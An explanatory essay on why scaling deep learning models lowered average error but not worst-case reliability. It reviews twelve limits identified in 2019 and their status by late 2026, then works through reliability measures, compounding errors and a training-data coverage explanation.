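# Why scaling fixed average-case competence but not worst-case reliability

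## Deep learning's limits in 2019 and where they stand now

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on examples. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds the network an example, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After millions of these steps, engineers usually freeze the weights and put the network to use.

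A network's training examples may be photographs, recordings of speech, or text from books and websites. The training distribution is the mix of cases these examples come from, including how often each kind occurs. If nearly all the photographs show daylight, night scenes are rare in the training distribution, and the network will probably do worse on them. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers, so they can compare models with each other and with people.

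By 2019 such tests had exposed many things that deep learning did badly. Twelve of these limits, ranging from commonsense questions about language to driving a car, serve as a sample here. By late 2026 four of them had been overcome, six had narrowed and two were much the same. This unevenness needs explaining because developers applied broadly the same remedy, scaling, to all twelve. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation. Here it also covers the later growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, and of computation spent while answering, mostly on written reasoning before the final answer.

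### Scaling laws

Researchers knew before 2019 that scaling worked, and roughly how fast. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading systems for translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character), image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on larger and larger slices of the same data, each slice about twice the size of the last. Error fell along a power law:

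ε(m) = α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error ε falls. Most earlier theory had suggested −0.5 or −1 for β, but the measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data at −0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at −0.07. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The curve is also flat at both ends. With very little data a model hardly beats guessing, and with enough data it reaches a level of error that more examples don't reduce.

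By 2019 engineers could use these curves to plan. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) estimated how much data each field would need to reach a target error rate, and found that language would need the most.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then fitted the same kind of curve to language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next, averaged over the whole test text. With enough data, loss depended on the number of parameters N as

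L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a thousandfold increase cuts it by about two fifths. Larger models also needed fewer examples to reach a given loss. On kinds of text that differed from the training text the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell in step. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still reads the result the same way: a few per cent per doubling.

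A scaling law therefore describes an average over test cases. It does not predict the result on any single case, or how quickly a particular skill will improve as the loss falls. The record on language, mathematics and learning from few examples shows how much that rate can vary.

### Commonsense questions

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing language understanding by asking what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit inside the suitcase because it is too large," "it" refers to the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know how containers work. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random, so a rule that ignores the changed word, such as choosing the nearest noun, succeeds only half the time. Levesque called the pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis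 contained the first one.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces programs' progress on the challenge. At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better on a variant of the test than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, a model pretrained on large amounts of text reached 72.5% on the standard set. In June another reached 89.0% on the variant, and by November the best score on the standard set was 90.1%.

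The team behind that last score, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), suspected in *WinoGrande* that models were exploiting accidental word associations. For example, if a sentence about lions eating zebras mentions predators, a model can guess that "they" refers to the lions because the two words are associated. The team paid crowd workers to write 77,000 new questions and kept the 53,000 that other workers confirmed as sound. Sixty-four simple classifiers then tried to guess the answers from a language model's numerical summary of each question, and the team discarded questions that the classifiers got right at least 75% of the time. People scored 94% on the remaining 12,282 questions and the best model scored 79.1%, a much wider gap than on the old test, where models had nearly matched people.

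OpenAI's GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to scores collected in *WinoWhat* (2025). The best recent evidence comes from a different test, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It consists of new questions that people find easy, including some on everyday physics and common sense, and that at least one model had got wrong in mid-2026. The top five of 18 models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

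Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom helped create the original challenge, do not consider any of this common sense. They think the schemas turned out to be a poor test of it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the group about this in 2011, predicting clever techniques aimed at one narrow type of sentence. The objection is strong against the 2019 scores, which came from models tuned on that type of question, but weaker against the 2026 exam, which covers twenty kinds of elementary task.

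### From school exams to research mathematics

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics. Their best network was a transformer, the design behind most language models since. It answered 76% of new questions of familiar types and 50% of questions that went beyond the training set, for instance with larger numbers. It got 14 of 40 questions right from exam papers for British 16-year-olds, which is an E grade.

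The network scored 90% or more on questions that only added and subtracted several numbers, or only multiplied and divided them, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets. It could add six ones together, but when given seven ones it answered six. Saxton and colleagues concluded that it had learned shallow tricks rather than a general procedure.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from school competitions for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Language models solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of them. On a small sample, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Making the GPT-2 model fifteen times larger raised its accuracy only from 5.4% to 6.9%. The team calculated that, if this trend continued, a model would need about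 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Letting models write out their steps before answering made them less accurate.

The trend did not hold. Vals AI, a company that tests models, measured 44.4% on MATH for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, about 10^25 times fewer than the extrapolation required. The top models passed 90%, and the company has archived the benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues had said that progress would need new algorithms, and they were partly right, since extra parameters alone did not produce these gains. Developers also trained on more mathematical text, found ways to benefit from written-out reasoning, and used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The gains are therefore not due to scaling if scaling means only increasing model size.

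Harder tests followed, including FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems with automatically checkable answers, which the research group Epoch AI tracks. The best score was 2.0% when a survey first asked forecasters about 2025, and 40.7% at the end of that year. In an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd put the best score at 94% by September.

By 2026 models were working on unsolved problems. In November of that year Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the proof as a library of roughly 17 million lines of code that the proof checker Lean can verify. In mathematics more broadly, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that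 a quarter of preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### Learning a new task from few examples

In a 2018 critique of deep learning, the psychologist Gary Marcus listed its need for large amounts of data as its first limitation. Results on the WinoGrande test illustrate this. The best 2019 system scored 79.1% when trained on about 41,000 questions but 59.4% when trained on 800, and random guessing would score 50%. A person can take the test after reading an instruction and perhaps one example.

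OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model released in 2020, popularized another method, called "few-shot" prompting. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Results were uneven at first, and GPT-3 scored only 5.2% on MATH with this method. But GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande was also a few-shot score, and it was eight points higher than that of the 2019 system trained on 41,000 examples.

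The comparison is rough. The answers to WinoGrande's final test set are private, so later researchers have mostly reported scores on a separate set whose answers are public. Some of those questions may have been in the training text of newer models. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions partly for that reason, and the high scores on their exam suggest that leaked answers explain little of the overall gain.

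Whether models can now learn a new task from few examples depends on what "few" counts. The examples in the prompt come on top of an enormous amount of training text, which probably included many similar tasks. The limit no longer holds if it concerns how much a user must supply to get a new task done, but it still holds if it concerns the total experience a learner needs, since a child gets by on far less text than any of these models. The verdict below uses the first meaning because researchers tested for that in 2019.

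### The twelve limits and their verdicts

Several of the other limits rest on work from outside mathematics and language:

- Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), on altered photographs
- Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the ARC puzzles
- Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong
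- Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues' *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018)
- Parisi, Kemker and colleagues' *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2019)
- OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019)
- the reports that companies testing self-driving cars file with the state of California

| Limit | The record by 2019 | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
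| 1. Commonsense language questions | Sakaguchi and colleagues: best model 79.1%, people 94% | 96–98% on new elementary questions of many kinds (Kelly and colleagues) | Fell |
| 2. Multi-step mathematics | Saxton and colleagues: 14 of 40 school exam questions | Models help to prove famous open conjectures | Fell |
| 3. Learning a new task from few examples | Sakaguchi and colleagues: 59.4% after 800 examples | A few examples in the prompt, or a bare instruction, usually suffice | Fell |
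| 4. Natural changes in images | Hendrycks and Dietterich: blur, noise and weather cause many errors | Much smaller losses of accuracy; unusual scenes still cause errors | Narrowed |
| 5. New combinations of known parts | Saxton and colleagues: complete failure to add more numbers than in training | Most everyday combinations work; long chains of steps still go wrong | Narrowed |
| 6. Abstract puzzles unlike any seen | Chollet: puzzles easy for people, very hard for deep learning | The best models solve nearly all puzzles of the original kind | Fell |
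| 7. Adversarial examples | Szegedy and colleagues: invisible changes to an image flip the answer | Attackers who adapt to a model still find inputs that defeat it | Persisted |
| 8. Confident false statements | Rohrbach and colleagues: captions name objects absent from the picture | Rarer, but the best models still make them | Narrowed |
| 9. Stable answers under repetition and rewording | Saxton and colleagues: removing a full stop changes 17 × 4 from 68 to 69 | Top five models average 85.8% when every repeat and variant must be right (Kelly and colleagues) | Narrowed |
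| 10. Learning after deployment without forgetting | Parisi and colleagues: new training overwrites old skills | Weights normally stay fixed after release; prompts and stored notes carry new facts | Persisted |
| 11. Robot manipulation | OpenAI: a robot hand turns a cube, but often drops it | Reliable on some set tasks, far from a person's general dexterity | Narrowed |
| 12. Driving without a human driver | California's reports: safety drivers still have to take over | Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, within set areas | Narrowed |

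The last column shows whether each limit has fallen, narrowed or persisted. A limit has fallen if the best models no longer score clearly below ordinary people, on average, on the tests that exposed it or on harder tests of the same skill. It has narrowed if failures have become much rarer but a clear gap remains. It has persisted if the original failure still occurs in the best systems and nobody has a general cure. These ratings are based only on the best systems, which matters most in row 9, where the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested scored from 18.6% to 92.4% on the same measure.

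Several verdicts are open to dispute. On WinoGrande alone, row 1 would read "narrowed", since GPT-4 still scores six and a half points below humans. In row 6, "unlike any seen" describes puzzles like Chollet's less well than it did, because developers have had years to train on them. A generous scorer could move row 10 to "narrowed" because long prompts and stored notes partly substitute for learning. The limit in row 12 has fallen for passengers inside a service area, but not for someone who wants to cross a country in winter.

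The scores depend as much on the date of scoring as on the rule. At the end of 2024, when FrontierMath was only months old, a fair judge would have called research mathematics out of reach. Part of that judgement still looked safe in the summer of 2026. On 12 August, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem, and Anthropic said the same. The proof came 100 days later. "Persisted" in rows 7 and 10 likewise means that the limit stood in December 2026. The table falls well short of supporting an explanation that requires either limit to be permanent.

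## How average error can fall while worst-case error does not

Average error can fall along a scaling law while a model does as badly as before on some cases. How far average and worst-case error can diverge depends on what is measured. The example here is an imaginary AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that decides refund requests for an online shop. Under the shop's rules, each request has one right decision.

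### Four measures

Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the agent decides request x wrongly and 0 if it decides correctly. Let p(x) be the probability that it decides x correctly on a single run, and let E be the average over requests drawn at random from all customer requests.

- Average-case error is E[ℓ(x)], the share of all requests that the agent gets wrong.
- pass^k is E[p(x)^k], the chance that the agent gets a request right on all of k runs. Unlike the other three, it is a success rate.
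- Worst-group error is the maximum over groups g of E_g[ℓ(x)], where E_g averages only over the requests in group g.
- Adversarial error is E[max over δ in S of ℓ(x + δ)], where S is a stated set of permitted changes and x + δ is the request after change δ.

Ordinary training reduces average-case error but may not reduce the other measures. Suppose that 98% of requests concern ordinary purchases and 2% concern gifts, and that the agent gets 1% of the ordinary purchases and half of the gifts wrong. Average-case error is about 2.0% and worst-group error is 50%. If a larger model cuts the error rate on ordinary purchases to 0.1% but does no better on gifts, average-case error falls to 1.1%, but worst-group error stays at 50%.

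*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap between average and worst-case accuracy in classifying photographs of birds. Waterbirds in the training set usually appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed one on land. A standard network classified 97.3% of test photographs correctly overall, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

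Training on worst-group error instead of average error did not reliably close the gap between the two. In a test of identifying celebrities' hair colour from photographs, both methods reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. The networks had fitted nearly every training photograph, so neither method had much error left to reduce. Adding a strong penalty on large weights prevented such a close fit. With the penalty, training on worst-group error raised that group's accuracy to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%.

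Adversarial error can be far higher than average-case error even if no group has an unusually high error rate. Suppose a customer can phrase a request in 100 ways that mean the same thing, and the agent has an independent 1% chance of getting each phrasing wrong. A phrasing picked at random fails 1% of the time, but someone who can try all 100 finds at least one error for 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of requests. Real phrasings resemble each other, so their errors overlap and the true figure would be lower.

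The set S of allowed changes has to be explicit, because with unlimited changes a customer could turn one request into a different one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) studied images and allowed only changes that shift each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. Its formula, the fourth in the list, still averages over the starting images. Worst-case reliability is stricter because it requires success on every input in a stated set.

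### Two models with the same average

pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. Programmers had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits tasks where a cheap check can pick out the good attempt. A shop needs the agent to be right every time.

Two models can both succeed 90% of the time but fail in different ways. Model A has a 0.9 chance of success on every run of every task. Model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

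| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All four runs succeed (pass^4) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| At least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| Success on the model's worst tenth of tasks | 0.90 | 0 |

B is more consistent, but A has no group of tasks that it always fails, so neither is simply more reliable. If the shop can easily check results, retrying makes A nearly perfect but does nothing for B. Even without a check, taking the majority answer of three runs lifts A to 97%. With B, the shop should find out which tasks B fails and give those to people. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against reporting accuracy alone, since accuracy doesn't show whether the work can be divided this way.

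Real models fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on the shop tasks in *τ-bench*, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on a single try 61% of the time and on all eight tries 25% of the time. A model of type A would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time (0.61^8). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k tries, is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k. A large gap between the two is a sign that tasks differ in difficulty.

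If a task succeeds on c of n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. For six successes in eight runs and k = 4, that gives 15/70, or 0.21, whereas the shortcut (6/8)^4 gives 0.32. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must leave the outside world unchanged for later ones. For example, if the agent pays out a refund on the first run, it faces a different task on the second.

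### One input in a million

Now suppose the agent decides all but one in a million requests correctly. A shop with 1,000 requests a day would see a failure about once in three years. Average-case error is 0.0001%, but the agent still lacks worst-case reliability. If further training cuts the set of requests it gets wrong to a tenth of its size, average-case error also falls tenfold, but worst-case reliability does not improve until the agent gets every request right.

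How hard the region is to find depends on what the searcher knows. Blind guessing takes about a million tries. If each try showed which half of the remaining possibilities contained the failure, 20 tries would be enough, since 2^20 is just over a million. Real feedback doesn't halve the possibilities so exactly, but it can still greatly shorten the search. An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which small change to the input raises the loss fastest, make that change, and repeat. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks this way and trained them on the altered inputs.

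Failures cluster, and someone searching for them can exploit this even without the model's weights. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics questions, each with about 100,000 variants made by changing names and numbers. In a question about juggling balls, about 82% of one small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

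Their search begins by sampling all variants evenly, then shifts towards the values that appeared in failures, and repeats. To estimate the overall failure rate, it gives each failure less weight the more the search favoured that variant. This produced equally precise estimates with up to 156 times fewer runs than even sampling. However, if a batch contains no failures, the search has no basis for favouring any values, and the team left out combinations of model and question where failures were too rare.

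### What another nine costs

Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. Each extra nine means a tenfold cut in error. If error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the amount of training data, a tenfold cut requires 10^(1/a) times as much data.

| Exponent a | One more nine | Three more nines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times the data | 1 million times |
| 0.35 | about 720 times | about 370 million times |
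| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times |

The middle row uses the steepest exponent that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017. On these numbers, nobody could reach five nines by collecting more of the same data. But the calculation assumes that the training method and the mix of data stay fixed, and developers change both, as they did on the way to solving the MATH benchmark. Adding more of the same mix is also an inefficient way to fix a rare failure, because of every 100 new training requests for the refund agent, 98 would be about ordinary purchases and two about gifts.

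Reliability also takes many trials to prove. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean trials show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing an error rate below one in a million takes about three million trials if none fail, and about 4.7 million if one does. Kim and colleagues note that leading models have perfect scores on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions. At the same confidence level, a perfect score shows only that the error rate on similar questions is below about 10%.

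Measuring a small error rate takes even more trials than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes ten million runs. Mistakes in answer keys are another obstacle. On old benchmarks where models score about 95%, researchers often attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions, but *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) warns that some may be real model errors. Confirming an error rate of one in a million by ordinary testing would require an answer key at least that accurate.

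The rule of three also holds only for trials drawn from the same distribution as later use. Three million requests from ordinary customers without a failure put no upper limit on the failure rate for requests written by a fraudster. Testing can establish worst-case reliability only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. Otherwise, establishing it requires a mathematical proof.

### Errors that compound

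Long tasks turn small error rates into large ones. If all 100 steps of a task must be right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The success rate over whole tasks is an average, but a high one requires something close to worst-case reliability within each task, because a single wrong step fails the task.

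In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this argument to claim that models which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time are doomed on long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. If a model has accuracy p per step, the longest task it can complete with probability s has ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, hardly visible on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer.

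Both readings assume that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never repaired. None of these assumptions holds in general. If errors cluster, more runs have no errors at all. Take an agent that gets half the steps wrong in one run out of 50 and makes no mistakes in the others. Its average error per step is still 1%, but it completes 98% of 100-step tasks. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine errors in ten also does well, completing about 90% of these tasks.

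Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, add that most tokens in a text are easy. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, and they suggest that success depends mainly on a limited number of key decisions. If a 1,000-token answer had 20 such decisions, each with a 99% chance of being right, and negligible error elsewhere, it would be right 82% of the time, against 0.004% if every token carried a 1% risk of error. They say that this model combines other people's findings and has not been fitted to a single dataset. It shows that LeCun's conclusion does not follow, but it does not establish how reliable long outputs are.

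One error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the first group tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, models made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. When a single request contained many additions, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate was constant, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

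A step's error rate can also depend on the length of the whole task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small reasoning model chains of simple arithmetic. The first 24 steps were right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference.

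These complications matter for forecasts of when agents will be dependable. The research organisation METR measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete at a given success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing per minute of task. The 99% horizon would then be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) would divide it by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, each further nine would arrive about two years after the last. METR's data already fitted this model imperfectly. The model predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts them at four to six times shorter.

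In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. He also pointed out that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold.

Even the decline is uncertain, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose the risk of failure at each step is 1% for half of all tasks and 0.1% for the other half. The overall success rate is then 64% at 100 steps and 48% at 200, whereas a single constant risk would give 40% at 200. The failure rate seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot distinguish a real decline from a mixture of tasks, and recommends recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints. Nobody knows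 how long a task current agents can complete 99% of the time.

### A ceiling from information theory

If reliability had a ceiling that scaling could not lift, the twelve limits might need no further explanation. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that many tasks do have one and defines it as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y is the right output. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the right output before anyone reads the prompt. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the prompt removes. A model has only the prompt to work from, so its output cannot carry more information about Y than the prompt does. This is a standard theorem and holds for a model of any size or design.

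R* is a ratio of information, however, not a success rate. Suppose the shop approves half of all requests, but its decision also depends on stock levels that customers don't mention, so the best possible guess from any request is right 89% of the time. H(Y) is 1 bit, and about half a bit of uncertainty remains after reading the request, so R* is about 0.5 even though a model can reach 89% accuracy. Adding the stock levels to the prompt raises R* to 1. Majumdar calls this kind of gap resolvable, unlike a subjective gap, as in creative writing, which no added information can close.

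The theory also explains the level at which scaling curves flatten out as the uncertainty that the prompt leaves. For the loss above that level, Majumdar quotes fitted exponents of 0.366 for data and 0.348 for parameters. Reducing both parts of this excess loss tenfold requires about 540 times the data and 750 times the parameters.

The ceiling explains few of the failures that matter here. By the paper's classification, R* is 1 for proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, so missing information does not explain Gemini's trouble with 35 × 43. It also does not explain adversarial examples in which the change is invisible, since people can still tell what the picture shows. Entropy and mutual information are averages over a whole task, so a low R* limits average performance too and cannot explain why a task has an excellent average and a poor worst case.

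The paper also shows that a long output's chance of being acceptable falls at least exponentially with length, under two strong assumptions: later tokens never undo an earlier error, and every step carries at least some fixed risk of a fatal error. Exponential decline follows almost immediately from these assumptions, as it did for LeCun. Models that check and revise their work violate the first assumption, and a fully specified task doesn't guarantee the second. Majumdar shows that a checker that corrects errors along the way slows the decline, and acknowledges that another of the paper's limits, a minimum failure rate based on entropy, is trivial for tasks with nearly determined answers.

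### What the arithmetic leaves open

Under these formulas, average and worst-case error can also fall together. For example, if one misreading of the shop's rules caused all of the refund agent's errors and more training corrected it, average-case, worst-group and adversarial error would all fall to zero.

When average error falls and worst-case error does not, the formulas do not identify the cause. The agent's 50% error rate on gifts could come from too few gift requests in its training data, in which case adding more would probably help. It could also come from a rule missing from the prompt, which no amount of training data would supply, or from customers who have learned which wording gets a refund and will try another once the shop blocks it. The measured error would be 50% in each case, so telling the causes apart requires knowing what the training data contained, who chose the inputs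 and how the model works.

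## Coverage of the training data

The refund agent's errors on gifts could come from thin training data, and the coverage explanation applies the same reasoning to deep learning as a whole. Coverage means how densely the training examples sample the kinds of case a model will later have to handle. A model does badly on cases that its training data covers thinly, so scaling removes a limit when it brings those cases into the training distribution. Much of this happens by accident, because a collection of text ten times larger contains many kinds of case that the smaller one lacked.

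The training data still lacks a long tail of cases. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they make up a real share of use.

### A learner that only memorizes

In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Marcus Hutter of DeepMind reduced this idea to a model simple enough to solve by hand. He assumes that every input belongs to one of infinitely many cases, each with one right answer. The learner stores the answer to every case in its training examples, so it is right whenever a stored case recurs and wrong on every new one.

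Let θ_k be the frequency of the k-th commonest case. The learner errs on case k if all n training examples missed it, which has probability (1 − θ_k)^n, and the case then comes up, which has probability θ_k. Adding up all the cases gives the average-case error:

E(n) = Σ θ_k (1 − θ_k)^n

Suppose the frequency of the kth most common case falls roughly as 1/k². A convenient choice is θ_k = 1/(k(k+1)), which makes the most common case half of all use, the next a sixth and the third a twelfth. A training set of n examples almost certainly includes any case much more frequent than 1/n and probably misses any case much less frequent. The boundary is where 1/k² equals 1/n, at k = √n. With these frequencies, the cases from rank K onward make up exactly 1/K of use, so the unseen cases make up about 1/√n. A more careful calculation gives 0.886/√n.

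With 10,000 examples, the learner has stored most of the 100 most common cases and some rarer ones, and it is wrong on about 0.9% of uses. With a million examples, it is wrong on about 0.09%. But any finite training set leaves infinitely many cases unseen, and the learner gets all of those wrong, so its worst-case error stays at 1 however many examples it trains on. This gap between average and worst case appears even when there is no attacker, the data has no noise, and the learner's design doesn't stop it from acquiring any skill it needs.

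How fast the average falls depends on how fast the frequencies do.

| Frequency of the k-th commonest case | Average error after n examples | Data for one more nine | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for m cases, zero for all others | e^(−n/m) | about 2.3m extra examples | 0 once every case has appeared |
| Falls exponentially with k | roughly 1/n | 10 times as much | 1 |
| Falls as k^(−2) | 0.886/√n | 100 times as much | 1 |
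| Falls as k^(−1.1) | about 1.2/n^0.09 | 100 billion times as much | 1 |

Real data look most like the lower rows. When frequencies fall as k^(−(1+α)), the error exponent is α/(1+α). The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured, 0.07 to 0.35, would correspond to frequencies falling as k^(−1.08) to k^(−1.54). Word frequencies in ordinary text fall roughly as 1/k. In a 20,000-word sample from a book, Hutter found that more than half of the distinct words occurred only once.

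Some tasks have a fixed set of cases that training data can cover completely. If a task has 1,000 equally common cases, the chance that 14,000 random examples miss any of them is less than one in a thousand. A model could then be perfectly reliable just by memorizing the answers.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he thinks it captures a true reason for scaling laws. Its main defect is that it leaves out generalization. A real network trained on a thousand photographs of buses can recognize a bus in a new photograph. One repair is to treat each cluster of similar inputs as a single case. The formula still holds if the clusters stay fixed as data accumulate, but Hutter thinks it more plausible that they change with the amount of data.

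### What a forecaster could have read in 2019

Hutter's paper came too late to inform predictions made in 2019, but a closely related argument appeared in June of that year. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why networks fit nearly all their training labels, including the wrong ones, even though according to textbook theory this should make them worse on new data.

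In Feldman's explanation, a class such as "bird" is a mixture of subpopulations: different species, seen from different angles, against leaves or sky. If the frequencies of these subpopulations have a long tail, many of them contribute exactly one of the n training examples. A lone example may be an outlier that will hardly ever recur, or it may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to appear again. The data doesn't distinguish the two cases, so memorizing both gives the highest accuracy.

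The current version of the paper, revised in 2021, works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of input, where the kth most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

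Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example and so prevents a network from memorizing individual labels. Feldman cites networks that reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits with this protection and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7% and 92.8%. Private training also adds random noise, so lost memorization may not account for the whole difference.

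Later researchers tested the theory more directly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) did so on language tasks by estimating how much a model's prediction depends on a particular training example. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites that study and an earlier one on images as support for the theory, but says nobody knows how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

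A reader of Feldman in 2019 could have predicted that more data would keep helping, and that the remaining errors would occur in rarer and rarer cases. The argument gives no way to tell which of the twelve limits involved few enough rare cases for developers to cover them in the training data.

### Photographs from new sources

Image recognition offers the best tests of coverage because several of its large training sets are public, so researchers can change them and retrain models on them. Many of these tests concern natural distribution shift, in which the test pictures are unaltered but come from a different source than the training pictures. ObjectNet, one such test set, shows household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms.

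*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared 204 models, most of them trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models that do better on ImageNet also do better on pictures from new sources, regularly enough that one score can be predicted from the other. The study therefore measured how far a model's score on new pictures exceeds the prediction, and called this effective robustness. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on a new set, a model that scores 75% and 68% has five points of effective robustness.

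Most techniques designed to make models robust added little or no robustness. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only some models, and the gains closed little of the gap. Most techniques also failed to help on tests that required a model to correctly classify a video frame and all of its nearly identical neighbours.

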